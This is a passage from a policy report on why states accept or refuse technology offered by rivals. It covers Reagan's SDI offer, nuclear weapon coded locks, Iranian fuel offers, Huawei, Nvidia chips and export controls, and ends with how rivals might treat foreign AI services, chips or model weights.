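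Gorbachev's behaviour suggests that this objection mattered most. He turned down open laboratories, which Reagan was offering immediately, so neither delay nor export controls can fully explain that refusal. On 30 October 1986, less than three weeks after Reykjavik, the Soviet leadership discussed allowing SDI tests in the air and at ground sites but not in space. The offer to share had not improved since the summit. The concession they discussed concerned how far the programme could go, the issue on which the summit had failed.

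Gorbachev's disbelief still mattered, because it let him dismiss the offer without discussing it. If he had believed Reagan, he would have had to explain why he preferred no shield to a shared one.

### The case that Reagan was sincere

Records of closed American meetings are evidence that Reagan meant his offer to share SDI, although Soviet officials could reasonably suspect it was a slogan to make the programme look harmless. Minutes from December 1984 give his goal as the total elimination of nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. In June 1986 he told his advisers that he would invite the Soviets to watch tests and then make the defence available "to them and to the world", as Weinberger noted in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1986). He was still pressing for an international version in February 1987, after Gorbachev had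 rejected the idea and even though several of Reagan's own officials plainly disliked it.

He also expected the offer to help SDI politically. When Weinberger asked at the February meeting whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement before going ahead, Reagan answered "Hell no!" He could sincerely want to share the system and still be determined to build it even if the Soviets objected.

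Savranskaya and Blanton call the offer "apparently sincere" and ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted it. Washington would then have been under pressure to deliver, despite what they expect would have been a "firestorm" of opposition from the military and foreign policy establishment. The offer might have proved empty, but Gorbachev would already have accepted SDI in return. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser at Reykjavik, told the American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

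Gorbachev could have asked for something smaller first, such as the drilling equipment on his own list. Agreeing would have let Reagan show, while giving up little, that he could get his own government to approve a transfer. Washington lifted its special controls on oil and gas equipment anyway in January 1987, three months after the summit.

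## Locks for nuclear weapons

The permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The technology already worked when the United States told the Soviet Union about it, 20 years before Reagan offered to share a missile defence that did not exist. Everybody is safer when other countries use PALs. Americans are better off if a thief or a rogue officer cannot fire a Russian, Chinese or Pakistani warhead, and a lock does little to help its owner win a war.

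Of the technologies in these cases, locks for nuclear weapons come closest to being a safety tool that one rival might give another. But the United States has been cautious about sharing them, and some of the countries that needed them most were wary of American help.

### How the locks work

In 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress. He saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. Engineers at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, designed a coded lock, and in June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

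A warhead explodes only if electrical signals arm it and a burst of high voltage then fires its detonators almost simultaneously. An early PAL was a switch that kept part of this circuit open until a soldier plugged in a portable controller and entered the code. Some of the first locks were simpler mechanical combination locks that physically blocked the weapon's use.

A thief could defeat an early lock by guessing the code. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so someone who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later locks had longer codes and shut down after a few wrong attempts. If a lock had a six-digit code and allowed ten attempts, the thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

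A thief with tools could also bypass the switch with a wire, without needing the code. To prevent this, American engineers moved the lock deep inside the warhead and connected it to parts the weapon cannot work without. Anyone trying to reach the lock would have to take the warhead apart, and some designs can disable the weapon if they detect tampering.

Building the locks into the warheads made them much better and much harder to share. An engineer can fit a padlock to a box without knowing what is inside, but has to know how a warhead is wired and arranged to build a lock into it. If Americans fitted their locks to another country's weapons, they would learn a good deal about those weapons, and the other country could learn about American weapons by studying the locks.

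The disabling feature also makes it reasonable to fear a hidden function. Unlike an ordinary machine, a modern PAL openly has something close to a kill switch, and the buyer has to trust that only its own officers can trigger it. Even without a radio link, a dishonest supplier could build a lock that stopped accepting the right code after a certain date.

Some governments dislike the locks for reasons unrelated to foreign suppliers. A lock might fail to open when the order comes, or the people who know the code might already be dead. The US Navy kept coded locks (PALs) off its submarine missiles during the Cold War. The BBC reported in 2007 that Britain, America's closest nuclear ally, had used a simple key to arm its air-dropped bombs until 1998.

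### Sharing a concept or supplying a device

"Sharing PALs" can mean several things, and they expose the two sides to very different risks.

| What the supplier shares | What the recipient must reveal or trust | What the supplier risks |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of a coded lock | nothing | very little |
| Design principles and lessons from experience | little, since its own engineers build the lock | clues to how its own locks work |
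| A finished lock outside the warhead | that the lock has no hidden function | the recipient takes it apart |
| A lock built into the warhead | the warhead's design, and that the lock has no hidden function | details of its own locks and warheads |

Once a supplier has explained a concept, it cannot take the concept back or hide a kill switch in it. The recipient's engineers have to solve the problems themselves, which takes longer and may produce a worse result. In the payoff model above, a concept improves the home product without adding any foreign equipment, so a state has almost no reason to refuse it.

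### Ding's study of four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States helped some rivals make their nuclear weapons safer and more secure but not others. The study compares four cases, using archives and about 20 interviews.

Ding's answer depends on how complex the technology is. A supplier can convey a simple technology in a speech or a short paper. Complex technology depends on know-how that engineers struggle to write down and usually pass on by working together. The more closely they work, the more likely someone is to give away a secret. Ding argues that governments therefore allow such help only where engineers on both sides already trust each other.

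| Recipient | Technology | Earlier contact between laboratories | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | simple | little | shared the concept |
| China, 1990–99 | complex | some | withheld PALs |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | complex | very little | withheld PALs, gave basic security aid |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | complex | extensive | cooperated |

### The Soviet Union: an idea to copy

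The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to lock its weapons too, so it told the Soviets about the American locks but did not share the hardware. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech.

Western analysts believe that Soviet engineers later built their own locks, but it is harder to say how much the American information helped. Soviet leaders already distrusted their officers enough to have the KGB guard warheads, so they might have thought of coded locks on their own. Still, the Americans risked so little by sharing the information that it was worthwhile even if it sped up the Soviet work only slightly.

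Moscow did not have to accept anything from the United States, announce an agreement or let Americans near its weapons, so most of the grounds on which Gorbachev later rejected a shared missile defence did not apply.

### China: a request that Washington turned down

Ding's Chinese case starts in 1990, but China had asked for help with PALs earlier. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) describes how Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and ran many of the later exchanges, so he writes as a participant who thinks they were worthwhile.

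Agnew returned from the 1982 Lop Nur visit with a Chinese request for help with PALs. Officials at the US Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, according to Hecker.

The legal argument was weak because the treaty bars nuclear weapon states only from helping states outside that group acquire nuclear weapons, and it counts China as a nuclear weapon state because China tested a bomb before 1967. American secrecy laws were a more plausible obstacle, since they protect information about how nuclear weapons work.

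China still had reason to want help in the 1990s. A Los Alamos paper of May 1994, co-written by Hecker, concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. Its warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", so an accident that set off the conventional explosive at one point could cause a nuclear explosion. When Hecker visited China's weapons laboratory that October, Chinese scientists showed particular interest in working together on weapon safety and security.

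Washington approved a much narrower programme. The State Department limited the first exchanges to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised them. In June 1998 the programme held its most important activity, a week-long demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and keeping track of nuclear material.

In 1999 a US House committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and American officials, fearing leaks, discouraged their scientists from trying to restore it. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel warned against giving up scientific contacts, which it thought could improve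 safety.

Before cooperation could resume, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted by 2004 an American letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both countries. The Cox Report had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, whose relatives came to believe they had copied American work. Hecker reports that the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Neither side gave way, and the laboratories never resumed the programme.

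These events complicate Ding's explanation. Chinese and American weapons scientists had been visiting each other since 1978, and by 1994 they knew one another well enough to discuss weapons safety. Ding could fairly reply that visits build much less trust than years of joint work, but they never did joint work on weapons because Washington kept them to other subjects. Trust between engineers therefore depended partly on government decisions, so it cannot fully explain those decisions.

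By the definition used here, the United States withheld PALs from China. China might have refused a finished product. Ding reports that American officials doubted China would accept American devices in its warheads, and it seems very unlikely that it would have. But the request Agnew brought home was for help, which American engineers could have given without supplying any hardware.

China may also have found another supplier. The 1994 Los Alamos paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. Hecker has since found signs in Russian sources that the two countries' weapons laboratories cooperated closely from 1992 onwards. Most of this work concerned weapons science, not security, so the suggestion about PALs remains a guess.

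### Pakistan: did it turn the locks down?

The evidence goes against the common claim that Pakistan refused American permissive action links (PALs) because it feared a kill switch. If the claim were true, this would be the clearest refusal of a safety technology on record.

American officials debated sharing nuclear security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Weapons scientists were in favour. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfers would be illegal under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law, and the Bush administration decided that it could not share permissive action links (PALs). The best-known source for this account is a New York Times report of November 2007 by David Sanger and William Broad. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes the main passage.

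The report mentions the kill switch only after that, as an additional difficulty. It says the Pakistanis suspected that American technology in their warheads could let the Americans "turn off their weapons". Later accounts repeat this suspicion but leave out the American decision.

The United States withheld PALs, so Pakistan had no offer to refuse. Pakistan would probably have refused American-made locks inside its warheads. Ding's account supports this, since Pakistani officials wanted to learn the concept without revealing their designs. The Soviet Union had received that kind of help.

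The legal obstacle was more serious than in the Chinese case. Pakistan never signed the treaty and tested its first weapon in 1998, so the treaty does not count it as a nuclear weapon state. American officials also worried that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Another argument against sharing was that a country with good locks may feel safe enough to keep its weapons assembled and spread out, which creates new dangers. But many American nuclear experts thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists.

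Pakistan did accept about $100 million in basic security aid, which according to the Times ranged from helicopters and night-vision goggles to nuclear detectors. Pakistan could use this equipment without showing Americans its warheads, and it would not tell them where the warheads were kept. In the terms used here this is partial acceptance, because Pakistan refused anything that touched the weapons.

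Pakistan had reasons for its suspicion. In 1990 the United States stopped delivery of F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for, because of Pakistan's nuclear programme. American commentators also openly discussed how US forces might seize Pakistan's weapons in a crisis. A government in that position would want to be sure that nobody in Washington could disable its warheads, even if the Americans were sincerely concerned about terrorism.

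Pakistani officials have since said that they fitted coded locks of their own. Outsiders cannot check how good these are.

### Russia: complex work after long acquaintance

Russian and American weapons scientists had worked together before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1988 they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods for verifying a treaty. In 1992 Hecker first visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories, and the Americans began a programme of direct cooperation with them.

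The United States and Russia signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in December 1994. It let their scientists share information that they had kept secret from each other for decades, and the work went well beyond locks, which Russia already had. According to Ding, this contact made cooperation on complex systems possible until 2007. The scientists started with basic research, which carried little risk, and moved on to sensitive subjects once they knew each other. Hecker had hoped to take the same approach in China.

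Russia differed from China and Pakistan in other ways that could explain the result. Its weapons laboratories were desperately short of money and the United States was paying for much of the work, so Russia had a strong reason to accept. Americans feared that unpaid guards and scientists would sell nuclear material, which made the danger of doing nothing obvious. The United States also had less to lose from a leak to Russia, because the Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and China only about 45. Hecker notes that Russians worked with Americans as peers, while China would have had more to learn.

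### What the comparison can support

Ding's argument fits all four cases, but so does the simpler explanation that Washington shares when it expects to lose little. Telling the Soviet Union about the idea of a lock revealed almost nothing, and Russia already knew how to build advanced weapons. China and Pakistan could have learned much more. Four cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart, particularly because trust between engineers also makes a leak seem less likely.

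Complexity also doesn't explain why Washington gave China and Pakistan so little help that didn't involve supplying devices. By the 1990s the basic concept was public, so repeating it would have helped little. Sharing design principles and lessons from experience would have helped more, with less risk than sharing hardware. Jeffrey Lewis, the nuclear weapons scholar who quoted the Times report, notes that a colleague argued in 1999, after a coup in Pakistan, for declassifying basic information about permissive action links (PALs). Pakistan could then have used the information without accepting anything from the United States.

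The study is also about the supplier's choice, so its evidence about recipients is only second-hand. Most of its evidence on Chinese and Pakistani attitudes comes from Americans, who had reason to remember the other side as unwilling, because expecting a refusal excused their own decision to withhold the technology. The Chinese request of 1982 is better evidence because Agnew heard it in person, though his account comes to us through Hecker.

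Given those limits, the cases suggest that wary states object much more to foreign devices in their weapons than to foreign help in general. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws another lesson, that early contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, including on AI.

### US–China nuclear contacts in 2026

American and Chinese nuclear weapons experts have much less contact now than in 1994. In July 2026 Hecker described military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent". The two governments last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

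Officials have spent much of their limited contact since then on an American accusation that China has secretly resumed nuclear testing, which China denies. In February 2026, according to the Star Tribune, a US official said China had rejected seismic monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own test site in Nevada. This is a more direct refusal than anything in the history of PALs, though the equipment was meant to monitor China rather than protect its weapons.

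China has also reportedly proposed more openness. In October CNN reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories and that China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). They had also discussed visits to test sites, but only informally, mostly around meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026). Neither government has confirmed the report. Chinese scientists made a similar request after American scientists toured Lop Nur in 1990, asking to see the Nevada test site, but the Department of Energy refused.

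On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association notes that their statement set out no steps for managing those risks, and that Xi's remarks beforehand left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their arsenals.

Some contact has continued unofficially. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical projects that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protecting nuclear material from terrorists. In July 2026 American and Chinese experts met at a nuclear security training centre near Beijing that their governments had agreed in 2011 to build together. Thorpe doubts that the two governments could manage such a project today. The Nuclear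 Threat Initiative (NTI), the non-profit that raised money for the IAEA's fuel bank, helped to organise the meeting. It says strategic competition has "derailed official engagement" on the subject (NTI, 2026).

The initiative also took former senior American officials to Beijing on 9 and 10 November for a third round of talks on "fail-safe reviews", in which a country examines its own nuclear forces for ways a weapon could go off by accident, by mistake or without authority. NTI reports that the participants worked on principles for such reviews and discussed the risks that AI might add. As in 1962, the Americans are asking a rival to copy an idea. Each country would carry out its own review, so neither would have to show the other its weapons or install foreign equipment.

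## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases contain at least 28 offers. The table's last column gives the recipient government's answer, unless the supplier withheld the technology. Earlier cut-offs and sanctions include those that a third country imposed and those on other goods.

| Supplier and offer | Recipient | Condition | Cut-off possible later? | Fear of a hidden function? | Home alternative | Earlier cut-off or sanction? | Outcome |
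|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: slower chips, 2022–24 | China | none | yes | not stated | weak | yes | hedged |
| Nvidia: H20 chip, 2025 | China | none | yes | yes | weaker | yes | mostly refused |
| Nvidia: H200 chip, 2025–26 | China | test in a US laboratory | yes | some | weaker | yes | mostly refused |
| Britain, France, Germany: reactor fuel, 2005 | Iran | end enrichment | yes | no | unfinished | yes | refused |
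| Russia: share of a plant in Russia, 2005–06 | Iran | no enrichment at home | yes | no | unfinished | yes | refused |
| Six powers: five-year fuel reserve, 2006 | Iran | suspend enrichment | less likely | no | small | yes | refused |
| Russia: fuel for Bushehr, 2005 | Iran | return used fuel | yes | no | unfinished | yes | hedged |
| US, Russia, France: research reactor fuel, 2009 | Iran | hand over uranium first | yes | no | none yet | yes | refused |
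| Same fuel, with Turkey holding the uranium, 2010 | Iran | deposit uranium in Turkey | yes | no | unfinished | yes | withheld |
| US: regional fuel plant, 2025 | Iran | end enrichment later | yes | no | yes | yes | refused |
| US: free fuel, 2026 | Iran | halt or end enrichment | yes | no | mostly destroyed | yes | refused |
| US: fuel for Tarapur, 1963 | India | American fuel only | yes | no | none | no | accepted |
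| IAEA: fuel bank, 2010 | member states | open all nuclear sites | unlikely | no | varies | varies | unused |
| US: reactor technology, 2009 | UAE | never enrich | yes | no | none | no | accepted |
| US: reactor technology, to 2026 | Saudi Arabia | never enrich (until 2026) | yes | no | none | no | refused, then accepted |
| US: GPS | EU | none | yes, by region | little | none at first | none lasting | hedged |
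| US: GPS | China, India | none | yes, by region | little | none at first | yes | hedged |
| Huawei: mobile networks, 2010–20 | Britain | none | yes | yes | none | no | accepted, then refused |
| Huawei: 5G equipment, 2018 | Australia | none | yes | yes | none | no | refused |
| Huawei: 5G licence, 2019 | US companies | one-off fee | no | some | none | no | no buyer |
| Ericsson, Nokia: mobile networks, 2020s | China | none | yes | yes | strong | yes | mostly refused |
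| Huawei, ZTE: 4G equipment, 2020 | India (state operator) | none | yes | probably | unfinished | yes | refused |
| US: missile defence, 1985–86 | Soviet Union | accept SDI | yes | not stated | own research | yes | refused |
| US: idea of a coded lock, 1962 | Soviet Union | none | no | no | none known | yes | probably accepted |
| US: warhead locks, 1982–99 | China | no offer | – | likely | none known | yes | withheld |
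| US: warhead locks, 1998–2003 | Pakistan | no offer | – | yes | none known | yes | withheld |
| US: basic security equipment, after 2001 | Pakistan | none known | yes | little | some | yes | accepted |
| US: warhead security work, 1994 | Russia | sharing in both directions | yes | little | yes | yes | accepted |

### Earlier restrictions change the terms more than the answer

The table gives only weak support to the idea that a state that has already lost one foreign supply is more likely to refuse the next. It contains 24 offers, excluding the three technologies that suppliers withheld and the fuel bank, which nobody has used. Seventeen went to recipients that had faced an earlier restriction, and those recipients refused 11. The other seven went to recipients that had not, and they refused three, or four if Huawei's unsold licence counts. These figures treat Britain and Saudi Arabia as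 refusing, although each also accepted for a time. Six of the 11 refusals were Iran's. Without Iran, recipients with an earlier restriction refused five of ten offers, about the same rate as recipients without one.

Several rows contradict the claim. China let its companies buy Nvidia's slower chips straight after the 2022 ban. Pakistan took American security equipment a decade after losing its F-16s, and Russian weapons scientists worked with Americans after four decades of export controls. Conversely, Australia and Britain shut out Huawei because they worried about hidden functions, although China had never cut them off from anything important.

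A cut-off seems to have more effect on what a state asks for next time than on whether it keeps importing. India agreed in 1963 to run Tarapur on American fuel alone, but after losing that fuel it wanted a stockpile and several suppliers. Iran bought a stake in a plant in France in the 1970s and has since insisted on plants on its own soil. Both countries went on importing nuclear fuel.

### Conditions that end a home programme

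The evidence is much stronger for the claim that a state that would otherwise hedge will refuse an offer if it has to give up its home programme. Iran refused all five offers that required it to stop enriching at home, but accepted the fuel for Bushehr, which came without that condition. Russia made one offer of each kind within about a year, so distrust of Russia cannot explain why Iran answered them differently.

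The UAE accepted the condition, but it had no enrichment plant and so was not hedging. Saudi Arabia is harder to explain because it had no plant either, yet it held out for more than a decade, so a state can value a programme it has not started. The condition can lead a state to refuse, but many refusals happen without it. Iran refused the research reactor fuel it was offered in 2009, even though it could have kept enriching, and neither Nvidia nor Huawei asked anyone to close a factory.

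Suppliers also choose which states face the condition. They asked Iran to stop enriching because they suspected it of wanting a bomb, and a state that wants a bomb would probably refuse whatever it thought of its suppliers. All the evidence comes from nuclear fuel. Nobody has offered China unlimited Nvidia chips in return for closing Huawei's chip business, for example, so we don't know whether the pattern holds for other technologies.

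### Knowledge and devices

The claim that states accept knowledge more readily than devices rests mainly on the case of locks for nuclear weapons. China asked for help with these locks in 1982, and Pakistani officials wanted to learn the concept behind them, but both countries would probably have rejected American hardware inside their warheads.

Huawei's 5G licence was the fullest transfer of knowledge in the table, but it found no buyer because the United States had no large manufacturer that could use it. Gorbachev turned down visits to American laboratories, which would also have given his scientists knowledge. Meanwhile, millions of people in China and India use GPS receivers, Iran runs a power station on Russian fuel, and Pakistan took American helicopters and night-vision goggles.

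The claim is also partly true by construction, because a government that sends back a device leaves a record of refusal, while one that ignores a speech about coded locks does not. So the 1962 case could hardly have ended in a visible refusal.

How close a technology comes to a state's most sensitive systems better predicts whether the state will accept it. Pakistan accepted devices for guarding its sites but wanted none in its weapons. Civilians in China could use GPS, but the army wanted its own encrypted signal. Britain allowed Huawei equipment at the edges of its networks but not in the core.

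### Inspection and neutral guarantors

Britain's experience with Huawei supports the claim that inspection helps only a little. Britain inspected Huawei's equipment at a dedicated centre and kept using it for almost ten years, but then banned the company from 5G. Australia turned down a similar centre. The IAEA fuel bank has not persuaded any state to give up enrichment.

The case of fuel for Iran's research reactor contradicts the claim most clearly. Iran refused the exchange in 2009 but accepted a similar one in 2010, once Turkey was to hold the uranium, and the suppliers then rejected it. By that time, Iran would have been giving up a smaller share of its stock.

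Supply guarantees have also rarely been tested fairly. The six powers never stocked the fuel reserve they proposed for Iran in 2006, and the IAEA fuel bank's rules made Iran ineligible.

### When the home product falls short

China's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence that states relax a refusal when the domestic product is not good enough. Beijing let in some of the chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. It has been much stricter with Ericsson and Nokia, because Huawei and ZTE can replace them completely.

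Iran's case contradicts the claim. Its enrichment plant was unfinished when it refused European fuel in 2005, and bombing had destroyed most of its centrifuges when it refused American fuel in 2026. Neither situation made it more flexible about the condition, probably because it did not want the plant mainly for fuel. India's state telecom operator also waited years for an Indian 4G system, a delay the government could accept more easily for one small operator than for a whole industry.

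Australia and Britain had no domestic alternative to Huawei but refused it anyway. They could buy from Ericsson and Nokia instead. So a good substitute from any supplier the state trusts, foreign or domestic, makes refusal easy.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

Iran or China was the recipient in half of the table's 28 rows, and the United States was a supplier in 19. Some rows are also stages of the same dispute. For example, Iran's answer in 2006 depended heavily on its answer in 2005. The table probably contains about 15 independent decisions, too few for the counts above to mean much by themselves.

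Governments also have reasons to claim respectable motives, and the timing of China's complaint about the H20 suggests that it was partly an excuse. A government's motives are easier to judge from its response once someone addresses its stated worry, as Turkey did for Iran. China has complained about backdoors without saying what proof would satisfy it, which makes the complaint harder to take at face value.

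The table gives one position per country, but governments and companies in the same country can disagree. AsiaOne reported that Chinese internet companies wanted the H200 so much that small quantities reached the mainland through intermediaries. European mobile operators are fighting the removal of Huawei equipment. A government's refusal is therefore weak evidence of demand in the country. An acceptance may not reflect a government decision either, because sometimes companies bought a product that nobody in government had thought about.

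The most serious problem is selection bias. Refusals produce diplomatic cables, angry speeches and news reports, while purchases that go smoothly leave little record, so anyone who collects famous cases will overestimate how often states refuse.

### Technology that rivals accepted

China has bought Western airliners in large numbers, even though each one ties its owner to foreign spare parts and technical support for decades. Airbus alone has more than 2,200 aircraft in service with Chinese airlines, according to ChinaTechNews's *Boeing's 200-Jet China Order Reportedly 'Falling Apart' In Standoff Over Engine Parts* (2026).

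The United States has shown it will use this dependence. In May 2025 it suspended export licences for aircraft engines and components, including engines for the C919, the airliner that the Chinese state company Comac builds to compete with Boeing and Airbus. It restored the licences by July.

A year later China agreed to buy 200 Boeing jets. Its commerce ministry said the United States would guarantee enough engines and spare parts (Xinhua, 2026, *China to purchase 200 Boeing aircraft in accordance with commercial principles*). The White House answered that maintenance after the sale was not part of the agreement, and in July one person familiar with the matter told Politico that the deal might fall apart without a compromise. In November Xiamen Airlines ordered 50 of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 jets, with a list price of about $7.4 billion and delivery between 2031 and 2034 (Ma, 2026, *Xiamen Airlines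 to buy 50 Boeing jets at substantial discount*). It is unclear whether Beijing got its guarantee, but it responded to a cut-off by asking for better terms, much as India did after Tarapur.

China has sometimes refused Boeing's aircraft. In April 2025 it told its airlines to stop taking deliveries in response to American tariffs, then let them resume in June. China can refuse Boeing more easily because it can buy from Airbus, but it still depends on American suppliers. In November 2026 America's GE Aerospace signed deals in China worth more than $12.9 billion, including 202 engines for China Eastern, according to *GE Aerospace Signs Record CIIE Deals Including 202 LEAP-1A Engines* (Comoglio, 2026). That would be two for each of the 101 Airbus jets the airline has ordered.

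Chinese airlines kept buying from Boeing even after reports of spying. In January 2002 newspapers reported that Chinese technicians had found more than 20 listening devices in a Boeing 767 that American contractors had fitted out for President Jiang Zemin. The Chinese government played down the story.

China's purchase of nuclear reactors contrasts more sharply with Iran's case. In 2006 China chose the American company Westinghouse, which Japan's Toshiba had just bought, to supply four reactors at Sanmen and Haiyang on the east coast. Iran's suppliers asked it to give up making fuel, whereas Westinghouse agreed to transfer its design to Chinese companies and taught them how to build the reactors. The transfer gave China a strong reason to accept, but it also helped create a competitor to Westinghouse. The reactors came into service in 2018 and 2019, several years late, and China has since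 started building its own versions.

China's chip industry depends on foreign technology in the same way. China accounted for roughly two-fifths of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024, much of it on foreign machines, and its manufacturers bought nearly all the American, Dutch and Japanese tools that export controls allowed. Beijing has welcomed these machines, which help Chinese companies make chips, but has held back imports of Nvidia chips, which can take sales from Huawei.

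These examples suggest that states usually accept useful foreign technology, even from a rival that has cut them off before, and refuse it in a few recognisable circumstances. But the airliner and reactor cases are also hand-picked. A proper sample would be drawn from all offers, whether or not they led to a dispute. The US Commerce Department's licensing records could provide one for China. Researchers would need to check whether the goods arrived under each licence granted and, if not, who stopped them.

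### Do export controls speed up home production?

Statistical studies have many more observations than the table, but they test only one step in the argument, namely whether losing a foreign supply pushes companies to build a substitute. If it does, each export control makes it easier for the state to refuse the next offer.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study found for this report. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods that could help its military. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. The study compares how Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods changed up to 2013 with how companies that had imported only the dropped goods changed.

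The affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to those of the other companies. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign sellers filled only part of the gap. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent, while their sales fell by 3.4 per cent.

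Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods reacted even more strongly, with related patent applications rising by 361 per cent. On the study's figures, the rate rose from a low base of about one application a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. The study had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax records, which leave out firms that had stopped supplying by then, so the response may look stronger than it was.

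When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a very similar one, they still found a rise in patents but could no longer distinguish the rise in R&D spending from chance. They also caution that they have not shown the patents led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

Studies disagree about whether a harsher measure, the US Entity List, increased R&D at Chinese companies. American companies need a licence to sell most goods to the foreign organisations on the list. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched Chinese companies on the list with similar ones not on it between 2015 and 2022 and found no rise in R&D. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* compared companies on the Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022 and found that R&D and patent applications both rose significantly, mainly where competition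 was intense.

One reason for the disagreement may be that the list shrinks the companies on it. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026) that listing cuts a company's revenue by 58 per cent, its workforce by 33 per cent and its assets by 36 per cent, without making it noticeably more likely to fail. A company that kept its research budget constant while losing 58 per cent of its revenue would more than double the share of revenue it spends on research. Studies that measure this share can therefore make a shrinking company look more inventive. The estimated losses may be too high because, as Albertson and colleagues acknowledge, the data do not show whether a listed company moved business to a new affiliate.

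Controls can also reduce the technology that foreigners bring to the target country. According to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields compared with unrestricted ones, while applications by Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly.

China has become more self-reliant over the longer term. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) linked Chinese patents to the scientific papers behind them and found that by 2025 the patents were more likely to draw on Chinese science than on any other country's. But China's spending on science was growing fast long before the chip controls, so we cannot tell from this trend how much the controls added. China also adapted in ways other than making its own copies of restricted technology. After the United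 States restricted chips, Chinese developers increased their work on freely available AI models much more than American developers did, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

It is also hard to tell how far American export controls caused China's switch to domestic chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will hold 50 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2026. That is a large share for an industry that had little to sell in 2023, and the controls gave it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. However, China has also expanded production of older chips, most of which foreign suppliers could still sell it. Its capacity for these grew four times faster than world demand between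 2014 and 2025. CSIS attributes companies' switch to Chinese suppliers partly to fear of future controls, but also to government pressure and better Chinese products. The controls probably sped up a substitution that China had already begun.

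## How rivals might respond to offers of AI access

If losing a foreign technology pushes a country to make its own, offering AI to a rival might slow the rival's domestic AI programme. The rival would first have to accept the offer, and its decision probably depends on how much access the supplier could later withdraw.

### What a cut-off would take away

A country can use another's AI through a remote service, through chips or through downloadable model weights.

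A remote service such as ChatGPT runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier sees what users send and can cut them off at once. A company that rents chips in a foreign data centre can lose access just as quickly.

Chips are less exposed, because the buyer keeps those it already has and falls behind only gradually.

Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers, and the supplier cannot recall the copy, only withhold later versions. The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest of 2025.

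In the payoff model above, a cut-off lowers the payoff by 150 for a state that bought without building a home product. That figure suits a remote service. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing the supply of chips does half as much damage as losing a remote service, and losing access to new weights does a fifth as much, whether or not the state has a home product.

| Form of access | What a cut-off takes | Worth building a home product once the chance of a cut-off passes | Worth refusing an offer that bans a home product once it passes |
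|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service | everything, at once | 18% | 40% |
| Chips | new supply and support | 36% | 80% |
| Weights | later versions | 91% | never |

Based on these numbers, a state can rely on foreign weights even if it expects the supplier to stop publishing them. It still needs chips to run them, so weights are less useful to a state that is short of computing power.

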